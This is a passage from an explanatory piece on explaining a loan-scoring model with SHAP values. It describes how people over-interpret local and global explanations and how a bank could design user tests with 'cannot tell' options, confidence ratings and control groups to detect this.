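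These numbers depend on who applies. If three quarters of applicants wanted home loans, the unrestricted rule about long terms would be right for only a quarter of them. A rule with high validity can also be wrong for a particular applicant. In the earlier gender example, the rule "gender changes the score by less than a point" would correctly describe the SHAP values of 92% of applicants but would be wrong for every woman who wants a business loan. An employee who applied it to one of these women would be making a global-to-local over-interpretation, even if the 92% figure were reported with the rule.

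### Testing an explanation before release

Xuan and colleagues recommend that tests of explanations include questions the explanation can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option, in addition to the usual measures. A bank could extend this method, which comes from Xuan and colleagues' earlier online study of 200 people, to test for both over-interpretations. With the loan model, the materials might look like this:

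| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | SHAP values for a long car loan with a clean record | Ranking by mean absolute SHAP value |
| Question it answers | Did the term count for or against this applicant? | Which feature contributes least on average? |
| Question it leaves open | Does a long term count against every applicant? | Was the term a main reason for a certain applicant's low score? |
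| New case that fits | Long car loan with a missed payment | Long car loan with a clean record, score 60 |
| New case that doesn't fit | Long home loan | Long home loan with a missed payment, score 40 |

The new cases test whether people apply what they have learned to other applicants. After the local explanation, they say whether the long loan term counts for or against the new applicant. After the global one, they name the main reasons for the new applicant's score. They can answer "cannot tell" each time. Someone who treats the explanation as a general rule will be right about the case that fits it and wrong about the one that doesn't, while someone who understands its scope will choose "cannot tell" for both. If the bank tests only cases that fit, it will mistake over-interpretation for understanding.

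People should also rate their confidence in each answer, because a wrong answer given with high confidence is better evidence of over-interpretation than a guess. The experiment with the Navigator didn't collect confidence ratings, so it can't show how firmly people believed their remaining wrong answers.

The bank should count how often people choose "cannot tell" when the explanation does contain the answer. Otherwise, a chart that confuses everyone into choosing "cannot tell" would score perfectly on the unanswerable questions. Neutral feature labels, like the F1 to F5 that Jalali and colleagues used, would keep people from relying on what they already believe about missed payments. Including a group that sees no explanation would show how much error other assumptions still cause.

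Showing the chart to further groups with a printed scope sentence, a second explanation, or both could fill the gaps in the research. About 100 people per group would be enough to estimate an error rate to within 10 percentage points. The bank should report scope errors and content errors separately, because a warning about other applicants won't help someone who misreads the direction of a bar.

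Employees who will use the global ranking at work could start by drafting a refusal letter from the ranking and an applicant's file, which is more realistic than answering multiple-choice questions. They should draft the letter before they see any of those questions, because the option "cannot tell" is a hint they won't have on the job.
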